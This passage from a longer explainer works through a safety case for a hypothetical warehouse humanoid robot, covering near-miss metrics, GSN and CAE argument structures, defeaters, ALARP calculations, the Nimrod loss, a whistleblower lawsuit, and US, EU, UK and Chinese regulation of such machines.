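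*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) suggests limiting the claim for aircraft to a short period. Test flights can support confidence in a few aircraft for the first six months, though they can't show that a whole fleet will be safe for decades. Those six months of operation then provide evidence for the next period. The warehouse could likewise begin with a claim about one robot for three months, or 1,500 hours. At a rate of 4.6 events per 100,000 hours, the chance of an event in that time would be about 7%. That may be tolerable for a fall inside the fence but not for a serious injury.

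### Near misses and stops as early warnings

Injuries are too rare to guide the daily running of one robot. Near misses, meaning events that could have hurt someone but didn't, happen more often and can reveal a problem sooner. The warehouse might track these measures:

| Measure | What a rise could mean |
|---|---|
| Stumbles per 100 walking hours | Worn joints, a wet floor or a bad software update |
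| Falls, with posture and location | The same causes, or stops that are too abrupt |
| Stops per 100 hours, by cause | More people nearby, dirty sensors or a failing radio link |
| People detected closer than 9.5 m, per 1,000 approaches | Poor lighting or new racking that blocks the view |
| Attempts to open the gate early or restart with a key missing | Time pressure or a confusing procedure |
| Dropped totes per 10,000 | A worn gripper or unsuitable loads |

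Suppose the robot normally stumbles once every 50 hours. In 20 working days it would stumble about eight times. If stumbles occur independently, the chance of 16 or more in that period is under 1%. The operator could therefore notice a doubling of the stumble rate within a month, whereas an injury rate might take centuries to measure.

Stops are harder to interpret. If their number halves, the robot may be making fewer needless stops, or it may be failing to notice people. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how to tell the difference for a driverless car's safety monitor. The log records each of the monitor's decisions to continue or intervene, along with the data behind it. A reviewer later judges what the monitor should have done and classifies each decision as correct, a false alarm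 or a miss.

Salako and Muhammad show that error counts that don't separate false alarms from misses can produce dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. In their invented example, 50,000 decisions include two false alarms (needless stops) and two misses (undetected dangers). If the log recorded only "four errors", an assessor could not tell this mix from four false alarms or four misses.

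If the robot stops and nobody is hurt, the stop may still have been unnecessary, because the worker might have turned away anyway. To classify the stop, the reviewer has to reconstruct from the recorded positions and speeds what would have happened if the robot had kept walking. This requires assumptions about what the worker would have done, so the classification of some stops will remain uncertain.

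The robot can't log a person it never detected, so the warehouse should record the area with separate fixed cameras and compare the recordings with the robot's log. The recordings should cover a sample of hours, including night shifts and times when the sun is low.

A falling number of stops or stumbles can't establish that the robot is safe enough. Driverless car companies similarly count how often a human driver takes over, and Zhao and colleagues consider that trend useful for planning but unsuitable as a direct basis for safety decisions. Nobody knows how many stumbles a humanoid has for every injury it causes, and the ratio could change with the next software version. Some of the worst events, such as a battery fire or an attack on the control network, may also happen without near misses first.

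## Assembling the argument and looking for its flaws

The hypothetical warehouse now has a hazard log, test reports, drill records and a calculated failure rate for the gate lock. An assessor could read them all without knowing which result is meant to support which claim, so the safety case needs an argument that links the results to the claims. Engineers usually draw this argument as a diagram because a missing link is easier to spot there than in 200 pages of prose.

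### Two ways to draw an argument

*ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) as the most widely used graphical notation for safety cases. In GSN, a goal is a claim, a strategy explains how smaller goals support a larger one, and a solution refers to a piece of evidence. Other symbols hold context, assumptions and justifications. One kind of arrow means "supported by" and another means "in the context of". A goal with no supporting argument yet is marked as undeveloped.

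In the warehouse, a goal might be "a falling robot cannot hit anyone". The strategy is to deal separately with people outside the fence and people who go inside it. The report on the fence's impact tests is one solution, the site record is context, and "nobody climbs the fence" is an assumption.

The other common notation, claims-arguments-evidence (CAE), has only the three elements in its name. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, restrict it to five kinds of step and require a side claim explaining why each step is valid. The warehouse entries below are assumed.

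| Step | Use in the warehouse | Side claim |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion (making a vague claim precise) | "Acceptably safe" becomes a set of conditions on each hazard | The conditions capture what people mean by safe |
| Decomposition (splitting a claim) | One claim for each hazard | The hazard log has no important omissions |
| Substitution (using an equivalent object) | Falls by the maker's second robot stand in for falls by the warehouse's own | Both robots match configuration record 1 |
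| Calculation or proof | The lock's failure rate follows from the rates of its parts | The wiring matches the diagram |
| Evidence incorporation | Sixty gate trials support the claim that the gate stays locked | The trials resemble real use |

Bloomfield and colleagues say they often omit side claims from their diagrams to save space, though a real case needs them. A reviewer should ask for these claims early, because an experienced engineer rarely gets the arithmetic wrong but may well forget to check that the tested robot had the same gripper as the one being deployed.

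Wei and colleagues point out that, in both notations, a box in the diagram refers to a test report or design document without a working link to it, so people have to trace the references by hand. They built software that makes the links and tried it on a case for an underwater vehicle.

### The warehouse argument written out

An indented outline can hold the same content as a diagram. The one below covers the fenced phase and assumes that the commissioning tests went as planned. The word GAP marks each place where a document does not exist, as placeholders did in Anderson and Dennis's nuclear pond case.

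- Top claim: the humanoid in configuration record 1 is acceptably safe for everyone who works in or visits the warehouse while it moves totes inside the fence.
  - Context: configuration record 1, site record 1 and the current hazard log. "Acceptably safe" means that every hazard that could kill has an engineered safeguard, and that any further safeguard would cost far more than it was worth.
  - Assumption A: people enter the enclosure only through the gate.
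  - Assumption B: the floor is dry while the robot walks.
  - Claim 1: a walking robot is a reasonable choice for this job.
    - Evidence: a comparison with a fixed arm and a wheeled humanoid.
    - GAP: the comparison covers price and speed but not injuries.
  - Claim 2: the hazard log has no important omissions.
    - Evidence: the task-based assessment, the STPA and a review by day-shift workers.
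    - GAP: no night cleaner has seen the log.
  - Claim 3: a falling robot cannot hit anyone.
    - Evidence: 60 failed attempts to open the gate early, the lock's calculated performance level, and 13 test falls in which nothing crossed the fence.
    - GAP: nobody has rehearsed how to reach a fallen robot that cannot confirm its posture.
  - Claim 4: the arm cannot crush a worker against the conveyor.
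    - Evidence: the same gate trials, and measurements of the finished layout.
  - Claim 5: a dropped tote cannot seriously injure anyone.
    - Evidence: gripper tests, including power failures.
    - GAP: the heaviest test tote weighed 18 kg, and the limit is 22.7 kg.
  - Claim 6: the robot cannot restart with someone inside.
    - Evidence: 60 attempts with a key missing, and a night-shift trial with two people.
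  - Claim 7: a battery fire cannot trap anyone.
    - Evidence: the battery test report and a fire drill.
    - GAP: the report covers new batteries, and this one charges 13 or 14 times a day.
  - Claim 8: a robot that loses contact with other systems sits down by itself.
    - Evidence: 60 tests that cut each link in turn.
  - Claim 9: an intruder on the network cannot disable a safeguard.
    - Evidence: an attempted break-in by hired specialists.
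    - GAP: the specialists did not try the maker's connection for software updates.
  - Claim 10: the robot cannot injure anyone by misreading a scene.
    - Evidence: the gate trials, which did not use the robot's cameras.

Anderson and Dennis's pond case also includes, near the top, a claim about the choice of robot. British nuclear practice calls for a study comparing the options before anyone argues that the chosen one is safe. Claim 1 is easy to leave out because the company has usually bought the robot by the time someone writes the case.

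The outline also shows that claims 3, 4 and 10 all depend on the gate lock. Claim 6 partly depends on it too, because a worker who can get in without opening the lock may not take a key. The protections for the four corresponding entries in the hazard log looked separate, but they could fail together.

Without the fence, three weaker claims replace claims 3, 4 and 10:

- Claim 11: the robot detects anyone approaching at 9.5 m or further.
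  - Evidence: 300 camera trials, and scanner trials at 6.48 m.
  - GAP: the trials are far too few to match performance level d.
- Claim 12: the robot halts and sits without falling.
  - Evidence: 60 stops on site and 3,000 by the maker.
  - GAP: these results still allow about one fall a year.
- Claim 13: if the robot falls, nobody is within reach.
  - Evidence: marked walkways.
  - GAP: nothing shows that people stay on them.

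A technician could close the gap in claim 5 in an afternoon with a heavier tote, but the gaps in claims 11 and 12 are much harder to close. Rueß (2022), in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems*, observes that safety engineering has mostly dealt with predictable machines in well-defined settings, usually with a human operator as the last resort. An unfenced humanoid is not predictable, its setting is not well defined, and it has no operator to fall back on.

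### Looking for reasons the claims could be false

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as a photograph of the gate open while the robot walks. An undercutting defeater removes support for the claim without showing that it is false, such as the discovery that a test used the wrong gripper. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest looking for missing hazards, personal bias and thin test coverage. They also suggest writing a counter-case that tries to refute the claim.

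Every loaded stopping test in the commissioning series took place on dry concrete, which undercuts any claim about stopping on a wet floor. The maker's engineer might answer that the robot slows from 1.0 m/s over 1.5 seconds, so on average it needs a horizontal push of about 7% of its weight, and the wet floor can provide 30%. The reviewer should not accept this, because the push peaks well above the average within each step. The peaks reach about 20% even for a person walking normally, and nobody has measured them for this robot turning with a full tote.

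In the fenced phase, claim 3 still holds, because it relies on the lock and the fence, and the robot's falls on wet panels all ended inside the enclosure. But a technician has to enter the enclosure to lift the robot after each extra fall, so rehearsing the recovery becomes more urgent. In the unfenced phase, the defeater makes assumption B a condition of use, so the robot must not walk on a wet floor. The operator then has to show that somebody will notice the water, perhaps with a moisture sensor by the dock door and a signed floor check before each shift.

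The gate switch has a different weakness. It detects a closed gate by a metal tongue that is bolted to the gate and slides into the switch. A worker who pushes a spare tongue into the switch can leave the gate open while the controller registers it as closed and locked. The sixty gate trials are no evidence that workers won't do this, because the testers had no reason to hurry. If each entry means waiting 40 seconds for the robot to sit and stand up again, the total is under three minutes a day, but a shift leader with a lorry waiting may still want to avoid the delay.

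The integrator can fit a coded switch, which accepts only the tongue it was paired with, and can shorten the wait. The operator can compare the log of jams with the log of gate openings. About four jams a day should produce about four openings, and a jam that clears without one suggests that someone bypassed the switch or cleared the jam with the gate shut, perhaps using a broom handle. None of these measures stops a determined technician from unbolting the tongue, so another condition of use is that a supervisor inspects the switch every week and takes the robot out of service if anyone has tampered with it.

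The person detector was required to detect people in any posture, but all the volunteers in the test plan were on their feet. They carried totes, wore dark clothes and bent over trolleys. Claim 11 therefore has no evidence from the cameras for anyone kneeling, sitting or lying down.

More camera trials would help, but testing the floor scanner would be quicker. The scanner sweeps at ankle height, where a kneeling or collapsed person is a larger target than the leg-sized cylinder in the original test. A person who stays in place also needs less separation than one walking towards the robot. The 6.48 m separation, which includes the length of a fall, allows 2.72 m for the person's own travel. Without that travel it drops to 3.76 m, so if the scanner detects kneeling and lying mannequins at 6.48 m, there is a margin of 2.72 m.

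When a person is on a stepladder or perched on a low shelf, their legs are not at scanner height. The integrator could test the cameras on these postures too, but until it does, the site has to keep ladders out of any aisle where the robot is working.

Bloomfield and colleagues base their templates on Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and the computer scientist John Rushby. It requires the writer to keep the defeaters and their answers in the case, and to continue until no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. Each doubt could in principle lower a numerical confidence in the claim, but Bloomfield and colleagues call that calculation a research topic. In practice, reviewers mostly judge whether a doubt still matters. The answered doubts are worth keeping even without numbers, because next year's reviewer can then see why the ladder rule exists before anyone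 removes it for being inconvenient.

### When a risk is low enough

The outline defines "acceptably safe" partly by the cost of further safeguards. This comes from the British principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In a 1949 case about a miner killed when an unsupported part of a roadway collapsed, the Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble of removing it. The employer may leave the risk in place only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

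Britain's Health and Safety Executive added outer limits in its 2001 guidance, which treats a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers in all but exceptional cases, and a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the employer must keep reducing the risk until the next step would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Anderson and Dennis explain that employers normally meet this duty by following established good practice and standards, and use cost-benefit analysis only where these do not fit.

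Suppose the operator is considering a scanner that blocks a restart while anyone is inside the enclosure. It would cost $12,000 over ten years. We assume that, with the key system in place, the chance that a restart kills someone is 1 in 20,000 each year, that the scanner would prevent 90% of those deaths, and that preventing a death is worth $3 million.

benefit = 10 years × 1/20,000 × 0.9 × $3,000,000 = $1,350

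The scanner costs about nine times its benefit. Whether that is grossly disproportionate depends on the threshold used. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear station in the 1980s, British regulators suggested a factor of up to three for risks to workers and ten for high risks to the public. With a factor of three, the operator could decline the scanner, but with a factor of ten it would have to buy it. If the true risk were 1 in 2,000, the benefit would be $13,500, which would cover the scanner's cost.

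Critics object that whether a safeguard is "reasonably practicable" can depend on a guess, made by the company that would pay for the safeguard while others bear the risk. The European Commission took Britain to the European Court of Justice over the phrase, arguing that it let employers escape a duty that European law made nearly absolute. The court dismissed the case in 2007 because the Commission had not shown that the wording broke the law.

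Defenders of ALARP reply that a company that meets a fixed limit can ignore a $50 safety improvement. That is a good argument where good practice exists, as it does for fences and interlocked gates. It is weaker for unfenced humanoids, because there is no established practice and the operator has to rely on calculations with invented inputs.

Anderson and Dennis also mention that the comparison of options may weigh a prototype's long-term benefits against its immediate disadvantages. At the warehouse, this could mean accepting extra risk to a night cleaner so that later customers get a better robot. An operator who reasons this way should write the reasoning down where the cleaner can read it.

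### Leveson's objection and the Nimrod

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, objects to the practice of arguing that a system is safe. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that people who set out to do this will look for evidence of safety and give too little weight to anything else, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She thinks engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, while they can still change the design.

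The standard example is a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 soon after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review reported in 2009 that fuel had most probably touched a very hot air duct. Successive design changes had created the danger decades earlier.

BAE Systems prepared the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005 for the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and had treated the case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to the Ministry. QinetiQ supported the sign-off without checking the work properly.

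Agility's 65,000 hours could encourage the same assumption about a humanoid. A writer who already believes that the robot is safe will tend to assume that claim 7 is only missing a document, when the battery may overheat after a year.

Haddon-Cave thought a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss. He recommended shorter documents, written by people who know the equipment, and proposed the name "risk case" to discourage writers from assuming that the equipment is safe.

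Independent review is the usual answer to Leveson's criticism, but the Nimrod had an independent adviser, so calling a reviewer independent is not enough. British nuclear practice is more demanding. According to Anderson and Dennis, it requires two "legs", the developers' evidence of good work and an independent check of the finished software and the test programme. At the warehouse, the assessor could write a counter-case from the hazard log before reading the operator's argument, so that the operator's reasoning does not influence the search for flaws.

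Listing defeaters explicitly also answers part of Leveson's objection, though a writer can list many easy doubts and leave out the hard one. Starting the case during design probably helps most. While the conveyor is still a drawing, it takes an hour to move the jam-prone section outside the fence. Once the conveyor has been installed and paid for, people are more likely to settle for a warning sign. A safety case built this way is close to what Leveson wants, and the remaining disagreement is largely about whether the final document should argue for safety at all.

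Nobody has good evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents. Leveson complained that most papers on them offered opinions or instructions but no data on results. In a study for NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017) surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed practitioners. They reported seven claimed benefits, with evidence for and against each, but no measurements of the effect on accident rates.

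Serious oil and gas leaks on British offshore platforms became less common after the 1992 regulations, but we can't tell from the trend how much safety cases helped. In the same decade, the industry also got a new regulator, new rules on fire and explosion, and better leak reporting. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, which relies on strict requirements and audits instead, also has an excellent record. The argument for writing a safety case therefore rests on the six gaps in the fenced phase that the outline above exposed and the test reports alone would not have shown.

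### Whether safety staff are free to object

A reviewer who finds a defeater also needs an employer who will act on it. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, alleges in a lawsuit that the company dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns with executives. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that he filed the complaint on November 21, 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California.

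Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* describes Gruendel's complaint, which alleges that Figure had no formal safety procedures, incident reporting or risk assessments for its robots when he arrived. He says the chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer approved his safety plan but told him they disliked written product requirements. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator beside an employee, leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door, and that the company had no system for tracking such near misses.

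According to *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a note by the French law firm DDG, the complaint also says that Figure removed a safety feature for the sake of appearance without its safety staff's approval. It dates the dismissal to September 2, 2025, and says the company gave a "change in direction" as the reason.

Figure denies the allegations. Thubron, in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, reports that the company says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and will discredit his "falsehoods" in court. Gruendel says he received a $10,000 raise and written praise in July, the day after his impact tests, according to Gizmodo. DDG explains that California law presumes retaliation when an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a protected complaint, but the employer can rebut the presumption.

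Gruendel has asked for a jury trial. DDG's note of December 3, 2025 mentions no ruling, so the court had not tested either side's account by then.

An assessor can learn from the dispute without knowing who is right. If a maker keeps no record of near misses, the assessor cannot check the maker's claim that there were none. Without written requirements, the assessor has nothing to measure a sub-claim such as "the robot stops within 0.95 m" against. The assessor of the warehouse case should ask the maker for its near-miss records, its written requirements, a list of every safety feature it has removed since the tests, and the name of the person who approved each removal.

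A site safety manager who reports to the person responsible for getting the lorries out on time may get a worse appraisal for stopping the robot. In the assumed arrangement, the manager instead reports to a company director outside the warehouse and can stop the robot without asking anyone. The director can overrule an objection, but it stays in the safety case with the director's name and reasons. The assessor can talk to workers without their supervisors present and receives the same fee whatever the finding.

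## Who accepts the case and under which rules

The law requires employers to protect people at work and makers to sell safe machines. A safety case is a good way to show that they have done so, but most factories and warehouses have no legal duty to produce one. In most countries, no official would ask the hypothetical warehouse for its outline of claims or make it close the six gaps before the robot starts work. Several parties can still refuse the robot, but they vary by country, and many can act only after it has arrived.

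### The employer's duty in the United States

The general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires American employers to keep their workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The clause matters for humanoids because OSHA has no standard written specifically for robots, although its rules on machine guarding and lockout still apply.

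To enforce the clause, OSHA has to show that a hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that a feasible remedy was available. Consensus standards such as the R15.08 series are voluntary, but OSHA can use them as evidence that an industry knows about a hazard and how to reduce it. No finished standard covers falling humanoids, but an employer would struggle to argue that the hazard is unrecognised when Agility keeps its robots behind barriers because of it.

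The warehouse's own hazard log would also prove that it knew a fall could kill someone, but writing less down would be a mistake. OSHA could still rely on what the industry knows, and the warehouse would have no record of its fence, lock and tests to offer in reply.

OSHA does not approve robots before employers use them, so the employer decides whether to start, with help from any outside experts that it or its customers choose to involve. OSHA inspectors can issue citations and propose fines, but OSHA has to ask a federal court to halt work that puts people in imminent danger.

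### The field evaluation of Digit

Outside experts have examined at least one humanoid robot at a customer's site. Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* reports that the company's robot, Digit, passed a field evaluation by a nationally recognized testing laboratory (NRTL) at an e-commerce customer's fulfilment centre. An NRTL is a private laboratory that OSHA recognises as competent to test and certify certain products, mostly electrical equipment. In a field evaluation, its staff examine equipment where the customer has installed it.

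The inspectors looked for mechanical, shock and interaction hazards. Agility Robotics has not published the inspectors' checklist, but in an installation like this, mechanical hazards would typically include moving arms and gaps in the guarding, and shock hazards would include poor earthing at the charging dock. Interaction hazards could arise when a worker hands over a tote or enters the enclosure. Agility Robotics says the inspectors evaluated the robot on the customer's commercial production line.

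Agility lists six standards alongside the result, including ISO 12100, ISO 10218 and R15.08. It says it built Digit to comply with them, which does not mean the laboratory tested the robot against each one.

The result shows that an outside body that could have withheld approval was satisfied with one humanoid installation. Agility says the approval let it extend Digit's work from putwalls, the shelving where warehouses sort goods into orders, to recycling totes. It also describes Digit as "deployable, insurable, and regulatory-approved", but "regulatory-approved" is an overstatement because OSHA recognises the laboratory and does not approve the robot. Agility has not named the laboratory, the customer, the date or the version of Digit, or said whether the inspectors required any changes. An assessor would need the full report before giving the result much weight.

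Agility says field evaluations are site-specific. The inspectors saw a particular robot with a particular power supply, enclosure and workflow. At another site, the conveyor might leave a gap in the fence, or an electrician might wire the stop circuit differently. The evaluation of a fenced robot is also no evidence that Digit 5 can work safely without a fence.

The hypothetical warehouse could hire inspectors to do its own evaluation after the commissioning tests. They might well find a missing guard or a badly earthed dock, but a site visit is too short to measure how often the robot falls.

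### What the European Union requires of the maker

European law requires much more from the maker before the sale. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on January 20, 2027. The maker must assess the risks, meet a list of essential health and safety requirements, compile a technical file and sign a declaration of conformity. It can then apply the CE mark and sell the machine. The technical file contains much of the evidence a safety case would use.

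An integrator can take on the same duties. Under the regulation, machines arranged and controlled to work as an integral whole count as a single machine. Whoever connects the humanoid, gate and conveyor may therefore become the manufacturer of the combined system and have to declare its conformity.

Several of the essential requirements bear directly on the warehouse's safeguards:

| Requirement | With the fence | Without the fence |
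|---|---|---|
| A gate stays locked until the danger has passed, if people could otherwise reach it in time | The gate lock does this | No gate |
| Guards are not easy to bypass | Coded switch and weekly inspection | No guard |
| Nobody can start the machine with a person in the danger zone, or people get a warning and time to leave | One key per person | Sensors, or a warning before the robot stands up |
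| An emergency stop creates no additional risks | A fall during the stop stays inside the fence | A fall could hit someone |
| A power failure does not lead to a hazardous situation | Fence contains the fall and the gate stays locked | A standing robot may fall on someone |
| The machine is stable enough not to overturn or fall | Doubtful | Doubtful |

The stability requirement is hard for any walking robot to meet, even inside a fence. If a maker cannot fully meet a requirement, the regulation's general principles let it come as close as the state of the art allows. But an authority could point to wheeled humanoids, and the maker would then have to justify using legs. Claim 1 in the warehouse's safety case has to justify the same choice.

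The regulation covers machines that share a space with people without direct collaboration, which is close to what Agility means by "cooperatively safe". It requires makers to prevent dangerous contact there and to consider the psychological stress that working near the machine may cause.

These rules cover the product. Separate European laws require the employer to assess risks at the site, and EU member states may add their own rules to protect people during installation and use.

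### Learned safety functions and the notified body

For most machines, the maker can assess conformity itself. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six higher-risk categories that need an independent assessment. Four are mechanical products, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The fifth is safety components that use machine learning for a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The sixth is machines with such systems built in. The AI categories are among the changes from the 2006 list, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025).

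For these six categories, the maker must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The Machinery Expert Group (2026), in draft minutes of its April meeting, contrasts these categories with a second list of products, which makers can assess themselves if they fully apply suitable European standards.

It is unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a model that stops learning before the maker installs it, as the warehouse's person detector does. The certification company Intertek (2025) argues that it does, because the model's unpredictable behaviour comes from its training, whether or not it keeps learning afterwards. This reading would bring Intertek business, and the words "self-evolving behaviour" more naturally describe software that changes while in use. But a detector that has stopped learning can still miss a kneeling worker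 for reasons nobody can find in its code, which is a good safety reason for an independent check.

The European Commission plans to publish a guide to the regulation in the last quarter of 2026. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety consultancy, reports that only draft chapters are available so far. Until the question is settled, a maker would be wise to consult a notified body, because an unnecessary assessment costs less than withdrawing a robot from the market.

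In the fenced phase, the warehouse robot probably does not fit these categories, because the lock and fence protect people without any learned software. Without the fence, the person detector triggers the protective stop, so on Intertek's reading the detector needs assessment by a notified body. The regulation defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure and could increase a risk if it fails. The learned balance controller may meet this definition and need assessment too, because an unfenced stop protects people only if the robot stays balanced.

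If a product does not meet the requirements, the notified body must ask the maker to correct it and must withhold the certificate. The body cannot have designed, sold or installed the product, and its assessors' pay cannot depend on their findings.

A notified body's assessment may cover less than a customer expects. According to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), it covers only the embedded learning system, not the whole machine. The body could certify the person detector without deciding whether a 129 kg robot should walk among people. The certificate lasts at most five years.

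The Commission could close this gap by adding humanoids to the list. A category qualifies if it presents a serious inherent risk and meets at least one further condition, such as a lack of suitable standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risk. There is a strong case that unfenced humanoids meet both of those conditions. Any member state can raise the concern, and the Commission must then assess it immediately.

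### The AI Act after the July 2026 amendments

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would originally have applied its high-risk requirements directly to machinery. Amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026, changed this by moving the Machinery Regulation to a part of the Act where only a few articles apply, including the one that defines high-risk systems.

The Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by August 2, 2028. They will cover matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy, logs and reporting of serious incidents. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, says a maker should not normally need separate assessments under the two laws. It adds that the effect of the change depends on what the Commission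 writes.

The amendments left the Machinery Regulation's start date at January 2027, and the AI requirements could arrive up to about 18 months later. Digit 5 is due for general release between those dates, and its maker would still have to meet the existing machinery requirements, including any independent assessment of learned safety functions. Until the machinery rules have their own AI standards, makers can use those recognised under the AI Act. Advice from before July needs checking, because one of the notified bodies' sheets still includes an instruction to assess machinery directly against the AI Act.

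The amendments also clarify that software counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, but not if it only improves convenience or performance. A learned balance controller in an unfenced robot would count, while a program that only shortens the robot's route normally would not.

The dispute over "self-evolving" also affects whether the new AI requirements apply. AI in a machine is high-risk only if the law requires an independent assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. If frozen models do not count as self-evolving, the warehouse's person detector could be exempt from both assessment by a notified body and the new AI requirements.

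### Ordinary workplaces and nuclear sites in Britain

A British warehouse does not need permission from a safety regulator to start using a humanoid. The employer must assess the risks and reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable. If it has at least five employees, it must also write down the main findings of the assessment. The local council, rather than the national Health and Safety Executive, usually enforces these duties in warehouses. Council inspectors can prohibit dangerous work without first going to court.

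The operator of a licensed nuclear site must have a safety case, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can examine it and withhold permission for important activities. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a seven-month project on how AI could fit into such cases. In a regulatory sandbox, regulators and companies work through a proposed technology before anyone seeks approval to use it.

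The project covered two uses of machine-learning software, neither involving a humanoid. One searches X-ray images of welds for defects, and the other helps to sort and characterise nuclear waste. Both use models that perform a single task and do not learn after training. The participants drafted mock safety cases around three claims: that the requirements are defined well enough, that the system meets them at the start, and that it will keep meeting them.

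ONR found no fundamental reason the proposals would conflict with existing regulation. In its summary of the project, ONR says that the findings are not a formal regulatory position and that the safety of each application depends on its design and use. A company therefore could not cite the report as approval for its own system.

Tests must show with 95% confidence that the weld software detects at least 90% of serious defects. By the calculation behind the rule of three, 29 defects detected without a miss would be enough. Software that meets this target could still miss one serious defect in ten, so other layers of protection have to deal with those. In the waste application, the software currently detects about 80% of the items it looks for, and a conventional radiation detector checks the items it identifies.

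The developers trained and tested the weld software only on images of defects, so their tests cannot measure how often it would raise a false alarm over a sound weld. The warehouse's detection trials have the same limitation, because a volunteer approaches in every one. The integrator should also run the detector in an empty aisle and count the false alarms.

ONR expects operators to compare AI with the alternatives over the whole life of the system, and says the wider system will often need to protect against AI failure. It cites research it commissioned, which found no suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences, but concluded that AI could work in many nuclear applications when combined with other technology. The warehouse's fenced case follows this pattern, but the unfenced case does not, because it has no conventional backup for balance.

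Two other findings would apply well outside the nuclear industry. An operator can delegate work to suppliers but remains legally accountable, so it needs enough expertise to question what they tell it. An operator must also reassess an AI system when moving it to a new use, although some lessons from the earlier use may speed up the work.

### China's standards system

A committee under China's industry ministry issued a standards system for humanoids in early 2026. It organises existing and future standards into six areas, one of which is safety and ethics. The system is a plan for writing standards and does not approve any robot. Mandatory national standards have legal force in China, while recommended ones generally become binding only when a law or contract refers to them, so a buyer has to check each standard's status. The employer's main duties come from the Work Safety Law, and local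 authorities can order dangerous work to stop.

### The acceptance decision for the warehouse

Suppose the warehouse is in the United States, where the employer decides whether the robot can start work. The company director who oversees the site safety manager signs for the operator, and the manager responsible for getting lorries out on time does not sign. The maker signs for the robot's configuration and limits, and the integrator signs for the fence, gate and layout. The independent assessor signs a finding on whether the evidence supports the claim.

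American law would not stop the director from overruling the assessor, so the company adopts its own rule that the robot cannot start without both their signatures.

They first have to deal with the six gaps in the fenced case. The decisions below are assumed.

| Gap | Decision |
|---|---|
| Comparison with other machines leaves out injuries | Complete it before signing, because it might favour a wheeled robot |
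| Night cleaner has not seen the hazard log | Review the log on a night shift before signing |
| Nobody has rehearsed reaching a fallen robot | Rehearse with the dummy before signing |
| Heaviest tote in the gripper tests weighed 18 kg | Accept with a limit of 18 kg until the maker tests 22.7 kg |
| Battery report covers only new batteries | Obtain tests of batteries after 1,000 charges before signing |
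| Hired specialists did not try the connection for software updates | Accept with that connection unplugged |

The battery tests determine the expiry date. At 13 or 14 charges a day, the robot reaches 1,000 charges after about 75 working days, or three months. The maker would need about ten weeks to put a battery through that many cycles at the robot's normal pace, so it should start testing well before the planned opening.

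The record must also state the residual risk. We assume a 1 in 20,000 chance per year that a dangerous restart kills someone. For the gate lock, we assume the highest failure rate that performance level d allows, which is 0.006 dangerous failures in a 6,000-hour year. We also assume that 12 people enter before the weekly inspection finds the fault, that one person in 100 opens the gate too early, and that one in ten of those early entries is fatal.

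risk from the lock = 0.006 × 12 × 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.00007, or 1 in 14,000 a year

Together, the two risks come to about 1 in 8,000 a year. A single attendant who made every entry would bear nearly all of that risk. The risk falls between Britain's intolerable and broadly acceptable levels, so if the company chooses to follow the British approach, it has to keep looking for reasonable improvements.

A lock that meets performance level e would cut the lock's share of the risk by at least 90%. At the earlier value of $3 million for preventing a death, that would be worth about $1,900 over ten years. Even with the lower disproportion factor of three, the operator should pay up to about $5,800 for the better lock. The result depends heavily on guesses about how people behave at the gate, so the operator should revise it once the robot has logged how often people try to open the gate early.

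If the operator decides to start with the existing lock while it obtains a price for the better one, the record might read:

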